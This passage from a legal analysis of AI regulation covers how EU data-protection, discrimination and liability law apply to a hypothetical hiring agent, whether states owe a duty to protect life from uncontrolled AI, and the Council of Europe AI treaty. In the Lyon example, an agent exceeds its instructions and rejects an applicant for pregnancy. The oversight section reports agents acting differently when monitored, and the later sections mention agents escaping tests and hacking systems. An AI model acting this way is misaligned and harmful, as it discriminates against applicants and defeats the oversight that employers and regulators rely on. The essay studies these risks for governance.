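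It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. It also recommends enforcing access limits outside the model. In Lyon, the mail server could block any rejection that a recruiter hasn't approved, which is safer than a written instruction to the agent to wait for approval.

### When a fundamental-rights impact assessment is due

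Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, which specific harms those people face and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to the market regulator.

The duty to carry out this assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The logistics company is none of these, so it is exempt. A public hospital in Lyon that used the same agent to hire nurses would have to carry out the assessment, although a rejected applicant has as much at stake in either case.

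The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, narrows the gap by requiring an impact assessment for systematic automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions about people. That assessment covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, not just privacy. But the company normally keeps it internal and has to consult the CNIL only if a high risk remains after its safeguards.

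Both kinds of assessment suit a system that stays roughly the same. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent can change its behaviour between reviews. Deployers must update a fundamental-rights assessment when they consider that circumstances have changed, but they have to notice the change first.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

Suppose one of the 5,000 applicants is an experienced warehouse manager. The agent searches for her online, finds a public post where she mentions she is pregnant, and rejects her because she would be absent during the busy weeks before Christmas. Nobody told the agent to look for this information. She reads in a polite email that other candidates were a better match.

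Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment, because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse.

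The employer would probably argue that automation is necessary. The EU's data-protection authorities accept in their guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need it to draw up a shortlist. With 5,000 applications, this is harder to argue. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 417 hours, or three weeks for four recruiters working France's 35-hour week. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the necessity exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

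Even where an exception applies, the applicant can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The exceptions are unlikely to help in the warehouse manager's case, because information about pregnancy is health data. Article 22(4) allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It makes no exception for information a person has made public herself.

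The employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter sign off on the agent's list. The Court of Justice made this much harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have owed her the protection of Article 22. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who approves the agent's top 200 without reading the other 4,800 applications contributes very little to the decision.

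The warehouse manager still has to find out why the agent rejected her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

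An honest answer to the warehouse manager would be that the agent would have invited her if it had not found the post. The employer can give that answer only if the agent's records show this. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right matters most when a recruiter makes the actual decision with the agent's help, since Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply then. But it covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant could hardly use it before the high-risk classification takes effect in December 2027.

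### Who pays for what nobody instructed

Agents do surprising things even in simple jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude, running a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. In the warehouse manager's case, the employer may say it neither wanted the search nor knew about it.

This is a poor defence under discrimination law. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, and that where national law provides for compensation, she does not have to prove the employer was at fault. The burden of proof also shifts to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. An explanation obtained under the GDPR could supply those facts.

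The GDPR itself allows claims for financial and non-financial damage, and the employer escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a company could not escape liability simply by showing that someone under its authority had failed to follow instructions. Although an agent is not a person, a company that chose the agent and gave it access to the web can hardly have a stronger defence than one whose employee disobeyed instructions.

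The agent could also commit the employer to things the employer never approved, for example by emailing 43 job offers for 40 posts. Whether such acts are valid in EU contract law is one of the two main subjects of Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*. In a related case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind French courts, but they would have little reason to be more generous to an employer than the tribunal was to the airline.

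The warehouse manager might also consider suing the agent's maker. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, and under its recitals a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products put on the market after that date.

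These rules suit claims about agents well, but they cover the wrong kinds of damage for a rejected applicant. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under the directive's recitals, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability. An applicant might therefore have a claim if the rejection made her clinically depressed, but not simply because she didn't get the job.

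In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, and gave discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example of what it would help with. The directive would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters more for applicants' claims against the agent's maker, where ordinary national rules on fault still apply, than for claims against employers, where discrimination law already eases the burden of proof.

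| Legal basis | Who pays | Does it cover losing the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law | The employer | Yes |
| GDPR | Usually the employer | Yes, if the applicant proves damage |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The maker of the agent or a defective component | No |
| AI Act | Nobody pays the applicant; regulators can impose fines | No |

The employer will therefore usually pay first. It can try to recover the money from the seller, though their contract may limit the seller's liability. The applicant can complain to a market regulator about a breach of the AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act itself gives her no right to sue.

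### Whether product safety can protect rights

Critics object that rights cannot be traded off like product risks. The title of a 2025 article by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit places the Act between "the rock" of product safety and "the hard place" of fundamental rights. Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. That is a normal standard for a lift, since no lift is perfectly safe, but it is much less clear how much discrimination would be acceptable.

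Suppose tests show that the agent wrongly rejects 2% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. The provider improves it, and the figures fall to 1% and 3%. The risk has halved for both groups, which looks like a clear success in terms of product safety. But qualified women are still three times as likely as qualified men to be wrongly rejected, and the improved average does not make the treatment of a woman among the 3% lawful.

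Defenders of the Act can reply that human-rights law also involves weighing interests against each other. The EU Charter allows proportionate limits on many rights, and an employer can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages women if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Some protections are much stricter, such as the ban on rejecting a woman because she is pregnant.

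Rights law still applies alongside the Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that a system's place on the high-risk list does not make its use lawful, so the employer remains liable for discrimination even if the agent meets every technical requirement. Testing can also reveal discrimination that no applicant could detect alone, since a rejected applicant may know only that they were not hired. In an example that Gardhouse and colleagues also use, Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it marked down CVs that referred to women's activities.

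These replies justify using product rules alongside rights law, but they don't settle who decides how much unequal treatment a provider may accept before it sells the agent. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most of the people who write the Act's technical standards come from industry, and the standard on accuracy provides ways to measure it but doesn't set a sufficient level. If the standards on bias follow the same pattern, the provider will in effect decide whether 3% against 1% is acceptable, and an applicant can challenge that choice only after the agent has rejected her.

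### Whether anyone can stop it in time

The other major criticism concerns Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's actions in real time and can stop or reverse them. Someone must recognise when to use an emergency switch, or a rule set in advance must trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. The Lyon employer can withdraw a rejection while the post is still open, but it can't recover personal data that the agent has sent to a stranger.

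Speed adds to the difficulty. If the agent takes 20 seconds per application, it can process all 5,000 in about 28 hours. A recruiter who checks a random 5% at five minutes each needs about 21 hours, which is feasible. Suppose the agent has wrongly rejected 50 people. The sample of 250 would then contain two or three of them on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. A careful recruiter would probably find a mistake but might not recognise a pattern, such as a bias against pregnant women, from two or three cases.

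In recruitment, however, very little has to happen within seconds. The employer can hold all rejections for a week, require approval before the agent sends any email and block searches of applicants' social media. It can also compare rejection rates for different groups before decisions become final, where it has the data to do so lawfully. A recruiter doesn't need to understand the model's calculations for any of this. Hacker and Holweg similarly want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and the outside systems they use. Such controls take time, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can undermine the main reason for buying an agent. But even if the agent takes three weeks instead of two days, the employer still saves a good deal of work.

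The criticism becomes stronger as agents improve. They already sometimes behave differently when they expect to be monitored, according to research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, so a sample that shows no problems may not represent the rest of an agent's work. An agent might also become much better than any recruiter at predicting who will do a job well. A recruiter could read the fifty best applications, but would have no good way to tell whether a surprising choice reflected better judgement, a hidden bias or an aim of the agent's own. The employer could still limit which files the agent opens and which emails it sends, if the agent could not get around those limits, but would have to take the quality of the agent's choices largely on trust.

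## The climate judgments and a state's duty to protect life from AI

A state's duty to protect life could apply even to a model that is never released, whereas most duties in the AI Act depend on release. But anyone relying on this duty would have to show that a government, not a company, had done too little to protect life.

No court appears to have decided whether a state must protect people from catastrophic AI. The closest precedents are cases about a gunman, an explosion at a rubbish tip, heatwaves and toxic waste. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue from such cases that the duty already exists. They start from the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. In their view, this is a general principle of international law and has become part of the right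 to life, so states must regulate AI even though experts disagree about how likely it is to cause human extinction. They do not specify what the regulation should contain.

Sancin, a professor of international law in Ljubljana, introduces contributions from a Slovenian research project on AI and states' duties under the right to life. Druzin and colleagues answer opponents, including John McGinnis, who mainly criticize precautionary regulation as a policy and argue more about its costs and benefits than about what the treaties mean.

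### Known threats and dangerous activities

In 1988 a London schoolteacher shot a pupil with whom he had become obsessed, and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the authorities had done all that could reasonably be expected of them to avoid a "real and immediate risk to ..." that they knew of or ought to have known of. The Court held by 17 votes to 3 that there was no violation of the right to life, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*. The police had missed opportunities, but there was no decisive stage at which they should have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk.

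The *Osman* test suits a threat from a particular person to particular victims. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), by contrast, concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993 that buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. An expert report had warned of this risk two years earlier. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, although nobody could have predicted which residents would die.

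For dangerous activities of this kind, a state needs laws on "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision", as quoted by Druzin and colleagues. It must also make the people who run the activity take practical steps to protect the public. The duty can apply even when the danger doesn't come from a human decision, as with the mudslides in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008). Druzin and colleagues therefore see no reason why it should not cover an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes.

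### What the Court decided about Switzerland

In November 2016 an association of older Swiss women and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to do more against climate change. The association has more than 2,000 members, whose average age is 73, and heatwaves are especially dangerous for women of that age. The authorities and two Swiss courts rejected the request without examining its substance. The women applied to the European Court of Human Rights in 2020, and in April 2024 the Court ruled in the association's favour in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024).

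JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reports that the Court found a violation of Article 8, on private and family life, by 16 votes to 1, and unanimously found a violation of the right of access to a court under Article 6. Before this climate case, the Court had long applied Article 8 to pollution that harms people's health or quality of life. The Court did not decide whether the right to life under Article 2 also applied, but noted that the principles under the two articles are largely the same.

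Under the judgment, Article 8 gives people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change. States must adopt binding rules to reduce emissions, with the aim of reaching net zero within about three decades, and must apply those rules in practice. Switzerland had fallen short in several ways:

- Its target for 2020 was a 20% cut from 1990 levels, although its own government had found in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut 25–40%.
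- It missed even that target, with an average reduction of about 11% between 2013 and 2020.
- Its legislation set no targets for 2025 to 2030.
- It had never set a carbon budget, a figure for how much the country could still emit, or quantified its limits in another way.

The four individual women lost. The Court does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim in the public interest by someone not personally affected by the problem. Since climate change affects everybody, the judges set an especially strict test for individuals, who must show particularly intense exposure to its effects and a pressing need for individual protection. The women had medical evidence of how they suffered in the heat, but the Court considered that ordinary precautions could relieve their conditions.

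The association did not have to meet that standard or show that any of its members could. It only had to be lawfully established, dedicated to defending the rights of the people affected, and genuinely qualified to represent them.

Under the Article 6 ruling, Swiss courts should have seriously examined the association's complaint that the authorities were not carrying out existing climate law. But Article 6 does not give anyone a right to have a court force parliament to pass a new law.

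### Toxic waste and scientific uncertainty

For decades, criminal groups and others dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, known as the Terra dei Fuochi or "land of fires". About 2.9 million people live there (Sommardal, *A Landmark Judgment*, 2025). In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* that the state had violated the right to life (Article 2) by failing to deal with the problem. According to Blackstone Chambers in London, this was one of the first times the court applied Article 2 to large-scale pollution.

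The residents did not have to prove that the waste had made each of them ill. The Court asked whether there was a serious, genuine and ascertainable risk, as it had in the Swiss case. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life* explains that the Court considered the risk imminent for anyone living in the 90 municipalities on an official list. Italy had a duty to act even though scientists could not say precisely what the pollution would do to a given person's health. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, singles out the judgment for its focus on the right to life.

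The European Court of Human Rights also gave Italy much more specific instructions than it gave Switzerland, which could choose its own measures under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's body of government representatives. The Court's *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) gives Italy two years to introduce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform.

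### Due diligence beyond Europe

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted the right to life in General Comment 36, published in 2019. States must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies, and can violate the right even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues emphasize the Comment's support for a precautionary approach, but they acknowledge that the relevant passage concerns the environment. The Comment's most direct statement about AI concerns autonomous weapons. In the Committee's view, states should not develop and use these weapons unless they have established that doing so is compatible with the right to life.

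*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) also supports Druzin and colleagues less than they suggest. They cite it to show that a threat does not have to be imminent. Torres Strait islanders complained that the sea would make their islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The Committee did consider this future threat, but its majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. Governments could make the same argument about AI until a catastrophe happens.

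In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate companies under its jurisdiction. Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, not a guarantee of success. The standard is strict because the danger is so serious, and it requires states to act with precaution and follow the best available science.

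A country that hosts a dangerous AI project might have a duty to make a similar effort to protect its neighbours. But the opinion does not bind states, and it rests on environmental rules. The International Court would have to extend those rules to harm caused by software. It could hear a case between two states only if both had accepted its jurisdiction.

### A claim against the United Kingdom

Suppose an association with 3,000 members sues the United Kingdom in the European Court of Human Rights for letting companies develop AI that could escape human control, without requiring a licence or setting binding rules on containment. The United Kingdom is a natural choice because it is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, is not bound by the AI Act as a member state would be, and is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters.

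An EU country would be harder to sue. It could answer that the AI Act already regulates the most capable models and that only the Commission may enforce those rules. The Strasbourg court also generally presumes that a state respects the Convention when it merely carries out its obligations under EU law. The association could not sue the EU instead, because the EU has not joined the Convention.

The association would have to bring its claim in the British courts first. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a claimant cannot challenge the government's failure to propose legislation, so that part of the claim would fail there and could then go to Strasbourg. No judge has yet heard such a case about AI, so every step of the argument relies on analogy with the earlier judgments.

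The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a handbook on AI, says that states may have to answer for failing "to properly regulate private industry". But it is difficult to show that such a failure violated the Convention.

It is relatively easy to prove what the government knew. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the Court consistently ties these duties to what the authorities knew or ought to have known. Druzin and colleagues report that in September 2023 the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In the Swiss case, the judges likewise relied on governments having acknowledged the danger of climate change. Since Dowden's speech, AI agents have also escaped from an OpenAI test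 and broken into Hugging Face.

It is much less certain whether the risk is close enough. In the European Court of Human Rights' Swiss judgment, a "real and imminent" risk means a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is reasonably close in place and time. The possibility that an AI system will escape from a data centre at an unknown place and time does not fit this definition well.

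The association would do better to argue that developing such systems is a dangerous activity, as running the Istanbul rubbish tip was. Druzin and colleagues favour this approach because a strict immediacy requirement would make human-rights law useless against grave but uncertain threats. They cite judgments about a waste site and a reservoir. Both judgments followed disasters, but the Court held that the state's duty to protect life had existed while the danger was only potential.

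But engineers knew that rubbish produces methane and that methane explodes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI system would come to kill large numbers of people. The incidents of 2026 show only that testing hacking agents can endanger other organisations' computers. If one of those organisations were a hospital, patients could die. A claim about containment during such tests would therefore have a better chance than a claim about human extinction, and winning it could lead to some of the same rules.

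### Scientific panels as evidence

The Swiss women could rely on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988 and whose summaries governments approve line by line. The European Court of Human Rights gave the reports particular weight because the IPCC uses rigorous methods and has procedures for correcting errors. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened in the case disputed the findings.

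The judges used the IPCC's finding that human-caused climate change was increasing deaths from heat, although the IPCC had only "medium confidence" in it. A panel on AI that likewise stated its confidence in each conclusion could be useful in court even if its members had doubts.

The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support. Its first edition, in January 2025, recorded broad agreement that AI at the time could not cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about later systems, and some considered a loss of control implausible while others considered it likely. The association could cite this passage to show that the danger deserves attention, but the government could also cite it to show that nobody knows whether the danger is real.

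In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. As a UN body, the panel has a broader international basis than Bengio's report, and its findings could eventually carry similar authority to the IPCC's. But a preliminary report from a new panel is unlikely to persuade a court as much as six rounds of IPCC assessments did, especially if governments dispute its findings.

Surveys of researchers would not close the gap. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This shows that the worry is widespread, but a belief that something could happen is weak evidence in court. When the Strasbourg judges discussed access to a court in the Swiss case, they referred to future harms that are "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)"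 unless governments act.

The Italian judgment looks more helpful, because it required the state to act despite scientific uncertainty. But that uncertainty was about how visibly burning waste in Campania affected people's health, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI will exist at all. A court could follow the Italian judgment without accepting that every disputed danger triggers the same duty.

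The association therefore has an easier argument about information. Strasbourg case law requires governments to carry out appropriate investigations and studies before they decide on complex environmental policy. It also allows judges to relax the burden of proof when only the government holds the evidence. In AI, the companies hold most of the evidence. If the government had no power to inspect the companies' tests, it could not have investigated the danger properly. The association could prove this failure without establishing how likely a catastrophe is.

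### Who could bring the claim

The association's right to sue is less secure than the Swiss precedent suggests, because the European Court of Human Rights created its rule on associations specifically for climate change. The Court's reasons were that climate change concerns all of humanity, that such cases are complicated and expensive, and that future generations have no say in today's decisions. But all of these reasons would also apply to a loss of control over AI.

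The European Court of Human Rights has been reluctant to extend the rule, though. Less than ten months later, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), it refused to hear the associations because the pollution had not "directly affected" them. The Court made no exception even for toxic waste in an area with millions of inhabitants, so an association worried about future AI cannot count on one.

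Individual members would face the opposite difficulty, because a loss of control over AI might threaten everyone in Britain to about the same degree. Residents in Campania could show that they lived in a municipality on the official list, but no such list exists for a loss of control. A healthy person in Leeds would struggle to explain why she needed protection more urgently than her neighbours.

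A patient harmed when an escaped agent disabled a hospital's computers would not have this problem, because the Swiss judgment keeps the ordinary rules for people who have already suffered individual damage. The patient could sue over an actual failure, but only after the kind of incident the law should have prevented.

### Causation and developers abroad

It would be enough for the association to show that reasonable measures had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", in the words of the European Court of Human Rights. It would not have to prove that better rules would certainly have prevented a disaster. The court also rejected the argument that Switzerland's emissions are too small to matter, because each state has to do its share whatever other states do.

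This reasoning works better for carbon than for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide that a Swiss factory does not emit slows warming a little, wherever the rest of the world's emissions come from. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

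If British rules eliminated the risk from one developer, nine would remain:

1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 8.6%

A reduction of about a tenth could well count as a real prospect of mitigating the harm. But that estimate holds only if the other nine do not change their behaviour. If the British company slowed down and a less careful rival took its customers and engineers, the total risk might not fall. A country without a leading developer could not achieve even the initial reduction.

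Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which the European Convention does not bind. The British government could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London and restrict the use of foreign models in British hospitals or power stations, but it has no power to inspect a laboratory in California. Under the Swiss judgment, a state's responsibility is principally territorial, so the association could hardly blame the British government for not inspecting one.

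In theory, the Covenant could fill this gap. Under General Comment 36, states must also act against threats that arise on their own territory and endanger people abroad, and Druzin and colleagues think this clearly applies to AI. On that view, the American government owes a duty to the accountant in Leeds. But she has nowhere to enforce it, because the United States does not accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. The United States also rejects the Committee's view that the Covenant protects people outside a state's territory.

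### What a government would have to do

If the association got this far, the Court would have to say what the government should have done. The Swiss judgment lists five things that it examines in a climate case. Their counterparts for AI might look like this:

| What the Court looks for on climate | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| A timetable for carbon neutrality and a limit on remaining emissions | A limit on acceptable risk, or on capabilities that companies may develop without proven safeguards |
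| Intermediate targets | Stricter safeguards at each level of capability |
| Evidence that the state is meeting its targets | Independent test results and incident reports |
| Targets that follow the best available evidence | Thresholds that regulators revise as models improve |
| Timely and consistent action | Rules that apply before companies start using more dangerous models |

No court has endorsed the right-hand column, and the first row would cause the most trouble. The European Court of Human Rights doubted that a country could regulate climate change effectively without quantifying its emissions. Carbon emissions are a physical quantity, and scientists can estimate how much warming each tonne causes. The closest equivalent for AI is training compute, but it is an increasingly poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

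The Istanbul case suggests a more familiar measure, licensing, which the Court included among the rules that dangerous activities need. The AI Act requires no licence for a general-purpose model, but that does not necessarily put all EU countries in breach. A state may generally choose its own means, and a combination of inspections, containment standards and emergency powers might protect people just as well.

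According to Druzin and colleagues, General Comment 36 requires states to include "continuous supervision" in their protective measures. Effective supervision may be impossible for a system much more capable than its overseers. In that case, the state could comply only by keeping the system out of operation until someone found a way to supervise it. The duty to protect life may therefore be stricter than the AI Act's requirement of human oversight, because the state itself must ensure that the protection works.

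Judges would be reluctant to go that far. In the Swiss case, they gave governments little freedom over the goal of protecting the climate, mainly because the threat was grave and states had already committed themselves to carbon neutrality. They left governments wide freedom over how to reach that goal. Governments have not agreed on a comparable target for AI, so the Court would probably leave them wide freedom over both the aim and the means.

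A British government could also rely on two older cases about Swiss nuclear power. In *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997), people living near a power station could not show that it exposed them to a serious, specific and imminent danger. In *Athanassoglou* (2000), the Court found that the applicants were really objecting to nuclear energy itself, and that each country should decide whether to use it through its own democratic process. Both cases concerned access to a court, but the judges might reason similarly about a claim that Britain should not develop advanced AI at all. The association would be wiser to challenge the absence of particular safety rules.

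The government would add that AI also saves lives, for instance through better medical research. McGinnis makes a similar argument about regulation in general, contrasting AI's substantial benefits with existential risks on which there is no consensus. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, but one who accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. His argument gives a parliament a good reason to regulate, but less clearly gives an international court a reason to overrule a parliament that has weighed the same risks and decided otherwise.

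Tim Eicke, the British judge who dissented in the Swiss case, doubted that the Court was capable of this kind of review even for climate change. Switzerland's latest report to the UN climate bodies ran to 297 pages, and 21 experts from different countries had reviewed its previous one. The Court has no such team, and it would be even less able to judge whether a company's sandbox can contain its newest AI agents, because specialists do not agree on how to test that.

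### Judgments that come years late

The Swiss women waited almost seven and a half years from their first request to the authorities to the judgment. At the same pace, an association that made its first request in December 2026 would receive its judgment in spring 2034, long after the systems it had complained about became obsolete.

Applicants who won would still have to wait for the state to act. The Committee of Ministers found that Switzerland had still not done enough and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*. Eicke had warned that proceedings in Strasbourg could distract governments and delay the action they needed to take. He also expected that the law before the Court would often have changed by the time it ruled.

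A late judgment may be less useful for AI than for climate change, where every year of lower emissions still reduces the damage. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, a ruling that the government should have prevented it would not undo the loss. The Strasbourg court can order interim measures within days when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, but it mostly does so for people facing deportation. The court would need strong evidence about a particular AI system before ordering a government to stop it.

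National courts can be quicker. The Dutch environmental group Urgenda sued its government in November 2013 and won its first judgment in June 2015. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that, under the European Convention, the Netherlands had to cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020. In a country whose courts can apply the Convention this way, an AI case might produce an order in less than two years.

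### What a case could still achieve

The most realistic court order would require the government to assess the danger, obtain test results from developers and publish what people need to know about the risks they face. These duties follow fairly closely from the environmental cases, and a judge could impose them without deciding when superintelligence will arrive. The resulting information could also become evidence in a later case, when the danger might be easier to prove.

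A smaller disaster would strengthen the legal position considerably. If an escaped agent caused deaths, the state would have to investigate, and Druzin and colleagues argue that it would also have to prosecute the people responsible. They reject the excuse that developers could not predict what their system would do, and argue that going ahead despite a grave and unpredictable risk should increase a developer's responsibility. The government could also no longer call the danger hypothetical.

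The case law can also help a government that wants to regulate. Suppose Britain required a licence for frontier models, and a developer or a foreign government challenged the rule as an unjustified barrier to trade. Druzin and colleagues cite several rulings that would help Britain defend it. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The EU's Court of Justice allows restrictions before the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent, as long as they are objective and do not discriminate.

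Scientific disagreement is therefore a bigger obstacle to forcing a government to act than to defending a government's decision to act. An association suing for action has to persuade judges that the danger is serious enough, and the lack of scientific consensus is the main weakness in its case. A government that has decided to act needs only credible scientific support for its concern, which it could already find among the experts who consider a loss of control likely.

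## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

A treaty can set out a state's duties on AI directly, whereas anyone relying on the climate judgments has to infer them from cases about other dangers. The AI Framework Convention is the first binding international treaty to address AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

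In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the treaty as a way to apply states' existing obligations to AI, from a system's design to its retirement. The treaty creates no new human rights. The report helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

### What governments must do

Under Article 4, states must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with their human-rights obligations. Article 5 also requires measures to protect courts, elections and the separation of powers. Articles 7 to 13 set out principles such as human dignity, privacy, accountability and reliability. Some are much weaker than others. For instance, states must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight", but Article 13 only calls on them to enable controlled environments for testing AI.

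Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its existing laws sufficient can leave them as they are. It can also use guidance and other non-binding measures.

The provisions on remedies are more concrete. Article 14 requires states to ensure that people have an accessible and effective remedy when AI violates their human rights. If a system can significantly affect those rights, the state must ensure that authorised bodies receive documentation on it. People affected must get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and must be able to complain to an authority. This adds little to the GDPR for the job applicant in Lyon, but it would help her more in a country without a comparable law.

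Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards when AI significantly affects people's rights. States must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. The explanatory report lists examples of safeguards, including human review and, where appropriate, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". That would be a demanding standard for a superintelligent system. But the phrase appears only in the report, which applies it to systems that inform or take decisions affecting human rights. A model that designs other models inside a company may take no such decision until something goes wrong.

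Article 16 requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must reflect how severe and probable the harm is, apply repeatedly over an AI system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. The article requires testing before first use only "where appropriate".

Article 16(4) also requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe calls such bans "red lines" on its website, but the treaty itself does not ban any uses. Each state decides which uses are incompatible and what to do about them, so a government that seriously considered the question and banned nothing would still comply with the article.

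### Two ways to cover private companies

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets each state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

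The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. Once both countries are parties, an insurer in Oslo that uses AI to set premiums will have to follow rules that meet the treaty's standards, while an insurer in Kyiv will face whatever measures Ukraine considers appropriate. The database shows no declaration from the United States or the United Kingdom, but neither has to make one until it ratifies the treaty.

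The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies by implementing the AI Act. European companies therefore get few new duties, and the gaps in the Act remain. The treaty could still influence how judges read the Act, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets EU laws, as far as possible, in line with treaties the EU has joined. A lawyer arguing that the Act covers a model used only in-house could point out that the treaty is meant to cover an AI system's whole lifecycle.

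### Security, defence and research

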